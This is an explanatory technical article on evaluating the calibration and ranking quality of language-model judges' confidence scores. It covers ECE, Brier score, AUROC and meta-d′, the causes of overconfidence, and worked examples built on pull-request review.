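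With few cases per bin, however, chance alone produces gaps. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so random deviations in opposite directions add up across bins instead of cancelling. If the scores of 0.95 and 0.70 in the twenty-case example were correct, the average ECE for samples of that size would still be about 0.09. The observed ECE is higher, at 0.175. Seven or fewer acceptances out of ten would occur only about 1% of the time if the true rate were 95%, which suggests that 0.95 is too high. Six or fewer would occur about 35% of the time if the true rate were 70%, so the second group gives little reason to think that 0.70 is too high.

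An evaluator can estimate this chance level for any dataset by repeatedly drawing random labels, each positive with a probability equal to the case's score, and computing the ECE each time. In simulations of this kind, Roelofs and colleagues found that a perfectly calibrated model had a large average ECE with 200 cases and 15 equally wide bins. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates.

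They also propose choosing the largest number of equal-sized bins for which the share of positive cases never falls as the score rises. This works well if positive cases are more frequent at higher scores. But in the example with 0.81 and 0.89, the procedure would stop at a single bin and report an error of 0.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes the choice of bins as a trade-off, since using more bins hides fewer errors but makes each estimate noisier. The paper found that the choice of calibration measure could drastically change which recalibration method ranked best. A comparison of two judges is more convincing if the same judge is better calibrated under several reasonable choices of bins.

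The Brier score needs no bins, but it can be insensitive to miscalibration. In one of Hoessly's simulations with 300 cases, predictions equal to the true probabilities had a median Brier score of 0.167, and 95% of runs fell between 0.144 and 0.190. Adding random errors of up to 0.2 raised the median only to 0.179, which is within that range. Splitting the score into its parts shows calibration error more clearly, but it requires grouping cases, which brings back the problem of choosing bins.

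### When "calibrated" means something else

Some papers use "calibration" for a different property. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) combines a few human labels with many language-model judgments to estimate how good Amazon's search results are. The judge decides whether a product is relevant to a query and picks a phrase for its confidence, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". The paper maps the phrase to a number from 0.5 to 1, then converts that number into a relevance score by the usual rule for two-way verdicts.

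In their appendix, they describe an "ideally calibrated" system as one that scores relevant query-product pairs close to 1 and irrelevant pairs close to 0. They rate Claude 3 Sonnet as excellent by this standard because it scores nearly all relevant pairs at least 0.5 and most irrelevant pairs at most 0.4. They rate Claude 3 Haiku slightly lower, partly because it scores some relevant pairs between 0.6 and 0.8.

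The appendix's standard tests discrimination, because it checks which scores the judge gave to cases with a known label. Calibration concerns how often the label is positive among cases with a given score. If a calibrated judge scores 100 pairs at 0.70, 70 of them must be relevant, so a calibrated judge that is sometimes unsure should score some relevant pairs between 0.6 and 0.8. Calibration also requires the other 30 pairs to be irrelevant, yet the appendix's standard would count them against the judge too. A judge that always gives the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but fail the standard completely.

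Clear separation and calibration coincide only when every relevant pair scores exactly 1 and every irrelevant pair exactly 0. Otherwise, clear separation is little evidence of calibration, as the example of the judge with scores of 0.60 and 0.40 showed. To test calibration, one would count the relevant and irrelevant pairs in each score band and compare the relevant share with the band's mean score.

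In the same paper, Divekar and Majumder also found that averaging Sonnet's scores on a public dataset of shopping queries gave a significantly biased estimate of the share of relevant results. A calibrated judge's mean score would equal that share, apart from sampling error, so Sonnet's scores were not calibrated on that data in the usual sense, regardless of how well they separated relevant from irrelevant results.

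## Why judges' stated numbers are often miscalibrated

The usual error is overconfidence, which can be large. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is correct and the other contains a subtle error. The judge had to pick the better response and state a confidence from 0 to 100. The last column below adds accuracy and ECE.

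| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.118 | 0.16 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.121 | 0.13 | 89% |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.160 | 0.20 | 90% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 66% | 0.273 | 0.29 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.180 | 0.24 | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.264 | 0.29 | 90% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 0.310 | 0.31 | 91% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 0.327 | 0.35 | 88% |
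| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 0.362 | 0.37 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.393 | 0.40 | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.474 | 0.45 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 0.305 | 0.26 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 0.570 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.742 | 0.71 | 95% |

Ten of the 14 judges have a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than they would have got by stating 50% every time. Part of the reason is apparently that the judges' stated confidence varies little with their accuracy, and most of the variation in ECE comes from accuracy. A judge's mean stated confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the judge is overconfident in every bin. The sum, shown in the last column, is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the judges, while their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%.

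The lowest accuracies are odd because guessing would be right half the time on a two-way choice, yet Mistral-Nemo got only 20%, which the paper does not explain. Perhaps the scoring also counted unusable replies, or verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, as errors. If so, part of the ECE at the bottom of the table is not overconfidence in the ordinary sense.

The study also computed confidence in two other ways. It ran each judge ten times with some randomness and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority verdict. For eight judges, it also used the token probabilities of the two possible answers. Neither method was reliably better than asking the judge to state its confidence. DeepSeek-R1's ECE fell from 0.121 to about 0.07 with either method, but GPT-4.1's rose from 0.264 to about 0.35.

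Tian, Han and colleagues propose a remedy called a "fuser", a model that takes the verdicts, confidences and explanations of several judges and gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose to 86% and ECE fell to 0.064. A weighted vote among the judges, which does not use their explanations, reached 82% and 0.085, so roughly half of the gain came from pooling judges. The results depend heavily on which model is the fuser. DeepSeek-R1 did worse as a fuser than as a single judge, with its accuracy falling to 69% and its ECE rising to 0.214.

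A judge's stated confidence can fail to indicate which of its verdicts are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six frontier models attributed answers to authors of different ages. For five of the six, stated confidence either was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence also differed reliably between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model had produced it.

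ConfidenceBench, the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, gives a more favourable picture, but it tests question answering and not judging. Its 200 questions cover spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The prompt asks for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that it is correct. It explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among the four options. The 15 models were versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and one human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each. These are some of the results:

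| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

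Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the volunteer were right about equally often, which makes their Brier scores comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is twice the volunteer's, so the quality of stated numbers can differ greatly at similar accuracy.

### Training that rewards confidence

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot through further training called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores confident wording highly, the chatbot will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

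Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for this bias. They added a random confidence score, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10, to answers that people had preferred or rejected. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher one, even if people had rejected the answer. The study also found that chatbots' stated confidences on multiple-choice questions were spread over the scale before RLHF and mostly near the top afterwards.

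Post-training can't be the only cause of miscalibration, because base models' stated numbers are also miscalibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after post-training. Each model saw the four options of a multiple-choice question one at a time and gave a percentage for each. The average ECE across the six models was 0.39 before post-training and 0.61 after it, in the usual chat format.

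The base models' token probabilities were much better calibrated, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10 when the models simply answered the questions. Learning to predict text seems to calibrate token probabilities but not written ones. Post-training then makes both worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also found that post-training worsened the calibration of token probabilities on 22,267 factual questions, raising the ECE of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264.

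Post-training does not always make models severely overconfident. The best models in ConfidenceBench are post-trained chatbots, and developers can reward calibrated confidence directly, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does. The effect of training models to reason at length is unclear. *Beyond Binary Rewards* cites work in which deeper reasoning made models more overconfident, but in ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to about 0.12 at standard and high effort.

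### A preference for round numbers

People mostly write probabilities as round numbers, and a model trained on their text could learn to do the same. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* cites two 2026 studies as evidence that the confidences of uncalibrated base models cluster at a few values. This resembles the behavior of the judges described earlier that used at most 37 of 101 values.

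Rounding alone does little harm to calibration. If an otherwise perfectly calibrated judge rounds every score to the nearest 0.05, no score moves by more than 0.025, so its ECE can't exceed 0.025, which is a small fraction of the calibration errors on JudgeBench. The harm is greater if the judge hardly ever uses the lower values. A judge that writes only 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 can't report a probability of 0.60, and a preference for round numbers doesn't explain why, because 0.60 is also a round number.

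Rounding matters more for ranking because it creates ties, though ties also have other causes. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) asked Qwen3-8B whether its answers to trivia questions were correct and used the token probability of "Yes" as its confidence. About a third of all pairs of answers had exactly the same confidence, even though the model wrote no number. Many of the values were at the top of the scale.

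### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose that a model tends to endorse a claim because the prompt contains it, especially when the model has little information on the subject. In their example, a model that has never encountered the actor Kang Ji-hwan gives 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two confidences should add up to at most 100%.

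Their method, DINCO, uses this excess to correct the confidence. The model first produces an answer and several competing answers, called distractors. It then rates each one in a separate prompt, so that it can't adjust the numbers to add up. Finally, the method divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

adjusted confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

Here c₀ is the confidence in the main answer and cᵢ is the confidence in distractor i. The weight wᵢ is small if the distractor repeats another one or is compatible with the main answer. A separate language model estimates these relations. Suppose the main answer is 1980, with a confidence of 0.6, and the distractors are 1990 and 1985, with confidences of 0.6 and 0.3 and weights of 1. The total is 1.5, so the adjusted confidence in 1980 is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40. If the total is below 1, the confidence does not change.

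To test the hypothesis, they added up Qwen3-8B's confidences in competing answers to 1,000 trivia questions. A model that recognised its own ignorance would have lower totals on the questions it got wrong. Instead, both the mean and the median total were higher on those questions. DINCO also averages the adjusted confidence with a second signal, how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The table shows the contribution of each part:

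| Confidence | Qwen3-8B, ECE | Qwen3-8B, AUROC | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unadjusted | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| agreement between repeated answers | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO, the average of the last two | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

Qwen3-8B answered questions from TriviaQA, and GPT-4.1 answered harder ones from SimpleQA. Dividing by the total helps a lot in both cases, as expected if the model endorses rival answers too readily. But the confidences in the table are token probabilities of "Yes". When GPT-4.1 wrote its confidences as numbers, DINCO reached an ECE of 0.161 and an AUROC of 0.605, well below the 0.750 from repeated answers alone. Without the weights, dividing by the total raised Qwen3-8B's ECE to 0.358, because rewordings of the same answer counted as rivals.

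Other experiments show the same tendency with written numbers. In the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, only one option in four was correct, so the average ECE of 0.61 implies that the models gave high percentages to many wrong options. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) report that a Mistral model, when asked about the genre of "Amen", gave several answers, including drama, rap, rock and reggae, each with a confidence of 0.85 or 0.95. The reference answer was situation comedy.

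Suggestibility doesn't fully explain the miscalibration. Many of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers had a total confidence near zero, so the model often rejects claims it can't support. The judges on JudgeBench saw both responses side by side, which should make each response less suggestive, but most judges were still badly overconfident.

The correction also requires mutually exclusive claims. Three versions of a pull request could all be fit to merge, so scoring each at 0.8 is not contradictory. An evaluator could instead ask the judge separately how likely a version is to be accepted and how likely it is to be rejected. If the judge gives 0.8 and 0.6, the corrected probability of acceptance is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57. It is unclear whether this works as well for code review as for trivia.

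### A confidence that shares the verdict's mistakes

When a judge misses a bug, that oversight causes both its wrong verdict that the code is merge-ready and its high confidence in that verdict. In the running example, a judge without information about the library's existing function can't detect that version 1 duplicates it, so it has no basis for lowering its confidence.

GPT-4.1's repeated runs on JudgeBench fit this account. It was right on 63% of pairs with an ECE of 0.349, which implies that on average about 98% of its ten runs gave the same verdict. Most of its errors must therefore have recurred in nearly every run. A judge may also state more confidence in a verdict because the verdict is its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models stated about 18 percentage points more confidence in an answer when the chat presented it as their own rather than the user's.

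Studies of models' internal activity suggest that shared mistakes explain only part of the miscalibration. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested whether stated confidence just repeats the signal that produced the answer. In Gemma 3 27B, the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's activity just after the answer explained 38%.

Copying this activity from low-confidence cases into high-confidence cases lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Similar interventions at the point where the model begins its answer had no effect. The model seems to assess its answer separately after writing it, then retrieve that assessment when prompted for a number. A separate assessment could catch some mistakes, but it still draws on the same knowledge as the answer.

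Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that models' internal activity contains better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence does. They fitted simple linear predictors, called probes, to the internal activity of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, one probe tracked how often the model answered a question correctly (correlation 0.80), even though the prompt did not mention confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The first probe's success suggests that shared mistakes are not the whole explanation for miscalibration.

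When the model had to solve a problem and state its confidence in the same reply, the patterns of internal activity for accuracy and for confidence pointed in opposing directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63. When it only rated its chances without solving the problem, the similarity reached +0.26. This seems to conflict with evidence that confidence is usually better calibrated after an answer than before it, but similarity between internal patterns does not directly measure how good the written numbers are.

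Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models, using cases where the model was confident in a wrong answer and became less confident when the researchers substituted the right one. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of this inflation. Removing 3,000 of the model's more than 500,000 internal connections eliminated 74 to 79% of its bias toward high numbers in these cases.

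Adjusting the ten most important components lowered the ECE on one set of questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for a Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.020 for a Llama model. Some of this gain may come from lowering all confidences towards the model's low accuracy. A milder adjustment of the Llama model left a higher ECE, 0.063, but gave a better Brier score, 0.146 instead of 0.161. Still, the results show that part of the overconfidence arises when the model turns its assessment into a number. But the models were small, and someone who uses a judge through a commercial interface can't make such adjustments.

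### A missing base rate or standard

A change's chance of being accepted depends on how many changes the project accepts and how strict its maintainers are. Most prompts include neither, so the judge has to estimate both. In the Mathlib calculation, moving to the balanced subset lowered the justified score from 0.80 to 0.61.

A judge that assumes too high a base rate gives scores that are too high along the whole scale. In the Mathlib case, a score of 0.50 should have been about 0.28. A judge that is generally overconfident in its verdicts pushes scores away from the middle, so its high scores are too high and its low scores too low. A reliability diagram can help tell these two causes apart if there are enough low-scored cases. A judge that approves nearly everything will not produce enough of them.

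There is little direct evidence on whether telling a model the guessing rate improves its calibration. ConfidenceBench gives the rate, 25%, in its prompt, and the models clearly use it. On questions with unknowable answers, they tended to state 25%, even though some models were right considerably more often than that. But the benchmark has no version of the prompt without the rate, so it can't show whether including it helped.

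JudgeBench offers some evidence that a missing base rate is not the main cause. Each item has two responses and only one is correct, so a judge could tell that guessing would be right half the time, yet most judges were still far too confident. It may have mattered more that the prompt didn't state the standard used for the labels. The prompt asked which output was "better for the given instruction", while the labels depend only on which response is factually and logically correct. A judge could have preferred the response with the error because it was clearer, and been rightly confident that it was clearer.

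### Changes in wording

Rephrasing the request can change the stated number even when everything else stays the same. Xia and colleagues held nine models' answers to factual questions fixed and asked for confidence in seven ways. Three prompts used different scales: 0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100%. Two replaced the word "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", one as a list and the other as lettered options, and the researchers converted the chosen phrases to numbers. All the prompts were in English, so the study did not test the effect of changing the language.

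For a typical answer, the standard deviation of the seven confidences was about 0.10. It averaged about 0.05 for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.25 for OLMo-7B, the smallest model. Random numbers would have given 0.27. But for one wrong answer about a children's television series, GPT-4o's confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the prompt. Changing the scale or the key word generally had less effect than switching to phrases.

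A shift of 0.10 is as large as the difference between versions 1 and 2 in the running example, so scores from different prompts are not safe to compare. It also means that calibration depends on both the model and the prompt, so an evaluator who rewrites the prompt has to measure calibration again.

Stated confidence can also vary too little. In the same study, it changed less between answers with different meanings than random numbers would have. It is therefore stable when an answer is reworded, but of little use for telling a right answer from a wrong one.

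### When stated numbers are well calibrated

Some models are much better calibrated. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 spread its confidences over the whole scale, and its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. Its ECE of 0.069 is close to what even a perfectly calibrated model could get by chance with 200 questions. Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller model, had an ECE of 0.12 on trivia questions in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, where it chose its confidence from a set of named categories. Two of the JudgeBench judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, also had an ECE of about 0.12.

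Larger models tend to be better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models are not always better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked last in ConfidenceBench, behind both Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the same questions with the same prompt and had a quarter of Flash-Lite's ECE, so the difference must come from the models.

Calibration also depends on the task. Nearly all the models in ConfidenceBench were accurate and well calibrated on the calculation questions, but good calibration on easy tasks can be misleading. A judge that always states 90% is perfectly calibrated on a set where it is right 90% of the time, and badly overconfident on a harder set where it is right half the time. Several of the JudgeBench judges seem to state about 90% on average, so they might look well calibrated on an easier benchmark without being any better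 at recognising their mistakes. Good calibration is more convincing if the judge's stated confidence falls when the cases get harder.

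## AUROC: ranking positive cases above negative ones

A judge with badly calibrated scores can still rank positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure of this ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers an acceptance threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, plotting the true positive rate on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis at each step. These rates are the shares of positive and negative cases, respectively, that score at or above the threshold.

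In the calibration example with twenty code changes, maintainers accepted seven of the ten scored 0.95 and six of the ten scored 0.70. That makes 13 positive and 7 negative cases, and the curve has three points:

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.555. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the scores tend to be higher for negative cases than for positive ones.

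AUROC is also a probability. If s⁺ is the score of a random positive case and s⁻ the score of a random negative one, then

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The example has 13 × 7 = 91 pairs of an accepted and a rejected change. The accepted change scores higher in 7 × 4 = 28 of them and lower in 6 × 3 = 18. The other 7 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 45 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (28 + 22.5) / 91 = 0.555, the same as the area under the ROC curve.

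Dividing the unit square into a grid shows why the two agree. The grid has 13 rows, one for each accepted change, and 7 columns, one for each rejected change, both in descending order of score, so each of the 91 cells represents one pair. Each time the falling threshold passes an accepted change, the curve rises one row, and each time it passes a rejected change, the curve moves right one column. A cell ends up under the curve if its accepted change has the higher score, because the threshold then reaches that change first. Ties count half because the threshold passes all changes with the same score at once, so the curve cuts diagonally across their block of cells and leaves half of the block below it.

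*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains, for medical imaging, that AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case is rated above a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. It shows that this holds whatever the shape of the two score distributions. In its example, a reader rated 109 CT scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans form 2,958 pairs. The reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,487 pairs and both scans equally in 310, so the area is (2,487 + 155) / 2,958 = 0.893.

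They say the calculation simulates what the reader would have decided on seeing the two scans side by side. That interpretation is risky for language models. Their preferences between two items shown together often contradict the scores they give each item separately, so an AUROC computed from separate scores describes only those scores.

Ties can matter a lot when a judge uses few distinct values. In the twenty-case example, nearly half of the pairs are ties. Finer scores could give an AUROC anywhere from 0.308, if they broke every tie wrongly, to 0.802, if they broke every tie correctly. Software that drops ties would report 28 / 46 = 0.609, so an evaluator should check how a program handles them.

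### What AUROC does not measure

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing change of scale leaves it unchanged. The judge that gave 0.60 to every accepted change and 0.40 to all the others has an ECE of 0.40 and an AUROC of 1.0. Its AUROC would still be 1.0 if it gave 0.02 and 0.01 instead.

AUROC can therefore be used where calibration is undefined. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models that stated their confidence as high, medium or low. They reported only AUROC for this test because the three words have an order but no defined probabilities.

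The same property means that recalibration with a strictly increasing function can't improve AUROC. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) recalibrated the confidence of a Qwen2.5 model on the Natural Questions dataset. Its ECE fell from 0.539 to 0.016, while its AUROC stayed at 0.617.

AUROC does change in some of their other results. On TriviaQA, the same model's AUROC is 0.547 before one kind of recalibration and 0.417 after it. Recalibration doesn't change the answers, but the measure of answer quality also differs between the two results, so they probably describe different sets of answers. If AUROC changes when only the scale should have changed, the evaluator should check for a change in the data, new ties from rounding, or a fitted function that slopes downwards.

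AUROC also stays the same when the base rate changes, as long as the distribution of scores within each class does not change. Suppose the twenty-case data contained ten copies of every rejected change. The base rate would fall from 65% to 16%, and there would be 280 wins, 450 ties and 180 losses, so AUROC would still be 0.555. Calibration is affected, as it was in the Mathlib example. The share of acceptable changes among those scored 0.95 would fall from 70% to 19%.

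The condition about distributions often fails when the data come from a different source. Suppose seven people submit empty pull requests and the judge gives each of them 0.05. Every accepted change now scores higher than seven more rejected ones, and AUROC rises from 0.555 to 0.777, although the judge is no better at telling apart the original twenty changes. AUROCs from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the negative cases are about equally difficult.

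A third limitation is that AUROC covers every possible threshold, while a project uses one or two. The judge with scores of 0.60 and 0.40 ranks perfectly, but a project that accepts changes from 0.75 upwards would accept none of them. Judges with the same AUROC can also be good at different ends of the scale. Suppose two judges each score ten good and ten bad changes:

| Judge | Good changes | Bad changes | AUROC |
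|---|---|---|---|
| A | six at 0.9, four at 0.3 | ten at 0.3 | 0.80 |
| B | ten at 0.7 | four at 0.7, six at 0.1 | 0.80 |

Judge A is useful for merging changes without review, because all the changes it scores high are good. Using Judge B this way would let through four bad changes along with the ten good ones, but all the changes it scores low are bad, so it is useful for automatic rejection.

Statisticians disagree about whether AUROC can measure the average loss from a judge's errors. Critics argue that this interpretation weights wrong acceptances relative to wrong rejections differently for different classifiers, when the weighting should depend only on the application. Defenders have derived an interpretation that avoids this problem, but it still averages over many thresholds. An evaluator who knows the threshold and the loss from each type of error can compute the expected loss directly.

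### Two quantities called AUROC

For a judge with a two-way verdict, "the AUROC" can mean how well its score predicts the label or how well its stated confidence predicts whether its own verdict is right. The calculation is the same, but the positive class is "accepted" in one case and "correct verdict" in the other. Four judgments are enough to show the difference:

| Verdict | Label | Verdict correct? | Stated confidence | Converted score |
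|---|---|---|---|---|
| merge-ready | accepted | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| merge-ready | not accepted | no | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| not merge-ready | not accepted | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| not merge-ready | accepted | no | 0.6 | 0.4 |

- **Confidence against correctness:** both correct verdicts have 0.9 and both wrong ones have 0.6, so AUROC is 1.0.
- **Converted score against the label:** the accepted changes have 0.9 and 0.4, and the others have 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75.
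- **Raw confidence against the label:** the accepted changes have 0.9 and 0.6, and so do the others. One pair is a win, one is a loss and two are ties, so AUROC is 0.5.

An evaluator who computes AUROC from raw confidence and the labels gets 0.5 and may conclude that the judge cannot distinguish positive cases from negative ones. Reporting the 1.0 without explanation, however, suggests that the judge can sort a queue of cases perfectly.

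Research on human metacognition, people's assessment of their own thinking, has long separated these two abilities. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes first-order ("type 1") discrimination as telling apart states of the world, such as whether a signal is present, and second-order ("type 2") discrimination as telling one's own correct responses from one's errors. To draw the second-order curve, a researcher uses each confidence level in turn as the threshold and plots the share of correct responses at or above it on the vertical axis and the share of incorrect responses at or above it on the horizontal axis.

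Papers on language models usually call the second-order quantity simply AUROC. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026), for example, defines AUROC as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. An open-ended question such as "Who wrote this play?" has no positive label apart from the correctness of the answer, so there is little else to measure. For a judge of pull requests, AUROC can be measured against either the positive label or the correctness of the verdict, so the evaluator has to say which one a result uses.

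A second-order AUROC can also be computed from something other than the judge's own confidence. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trained separate models to predict when a language-model judge would be reliable, and most of them had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.78. Those figures don't measure how informative the judge's stated confidence is.

Ordering a review queue requires first-order discrimination, while deciding which verdicts to trust requires second-order discrimination.

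A judge can have a high first-order AUROC and a second-order AUROC no better than chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes a hypothetical model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its second-order AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a judge also always stated 90% and was right on 90% of both good and bad changes. Its converted scores would be 0.9 for changes it judged good and 0.1 for those it judged bad, which gives a first-order AUROC of 0.90.

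The four judgments show the opposite, which is unusual. Only half of the verdicts are right, but every wrong verdict has lower confidence than every right one. Fleming and Lau point out that someone purely guessing could not do this, because their correct answers would be flukes. A judge could do it if it got more information after giving the verdict and before stating its confidence, for instance by noticing a bug while explaining its decision. An evaluator who saw this pattern in a large sample could reverse the low-confidence verdicts.

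### Comparing second-order AUROCs

Second-order AUROC depends on how hard the task is as well as how well a judge assesses itself, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean better self-assessment. When a decision is easy, most correct verdicts rest on strong evidence and errors tend to occur in borderline cases, so even a simple sense of how strong the evidence is separates correct verdicts from errors. Servajean and Servajean found a rank correlation of 0.9 between second-order AUROC and the models' performance on the underlying tasks.

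To correct for this, they recommend a measure from psychology called meta-d′. It builds on d′, which measures first-order discrimination:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If a judge calls 84% of good changes and 16% of bad changes merge-ready, its d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal rater would need to produce the observed confidences. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 if the confidence reflects all the information behind the verdict, and lower if it reflects only part of that information.

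The ratios of GPT-5 and the two other models ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Using the ratio instead of second-order AUROC can reverse a comparison. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher second-order AUROC when classifying the sentiment of sentences than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when deciding whether sentences came from speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio.

The ratio requires a two-way decision, so Cacioli rejects it for open-ended questions. A judge's verdict of merge-ready or not merge-ready meets this requirement, but the method also assumes that the underlying evidence follows normal distributions, and Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 trials for each estimate. With a few hundred labelled changes, it is more practical to compare judges on the same cases and report accuracy next to the second-order AUROC.

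A more accurate model can have a lower AUROC. Cacioli tested four open models on 5,000 trivia questions and computed their confidence from token probabilities. The most accurate model, Gemma-2, had the lowest second-order AUROC, at 0.760.

Cacioli's results also changed when the labels were corrected. An automatic scorer had marked many correct answers as wrong when the model embedded them in a longer sentence. After the correction, Mistral's second-order AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and it dropped from first to third among the four models. The ranking changed because the scorer had missed more correct answers from some models than from others.

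Second-order AUROC is undefined for a judge with no errors, because there are no wrong verdicts to compare with the right ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 got every two-way choice right and so had no value, while four other GPT models had values from 0.644 to 0.919. If a judge makes only two or three errors, one more could change its value greatly. First-order AUROC is similarly unstable when nearly all cases have the same label.

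### Cases with no valid output

Judges sometimes leave out the number or return text that a program can't parse. The simplest option is to drop these cases, but AUROC then describes only the cases that the judge scored. Xie and colleagues apply a similar rule to pairs of versions, counting a pair only if both versions received a valid output.

Dropping cases can distort the AUROC unless the failures are random, and they often aren't. Kim and Kang dropped replies without a readable answer and confidence. The rate of usable replies was lowest, at 89.8%, for a Ministral model on one dataset, where long answers often reached the length limit before the model could write its probability. The dropped cases therefore disproportionately had long answers. When a model judges code, the dropped cases might be large or complicated changes, which are also likely to be harder to assess.

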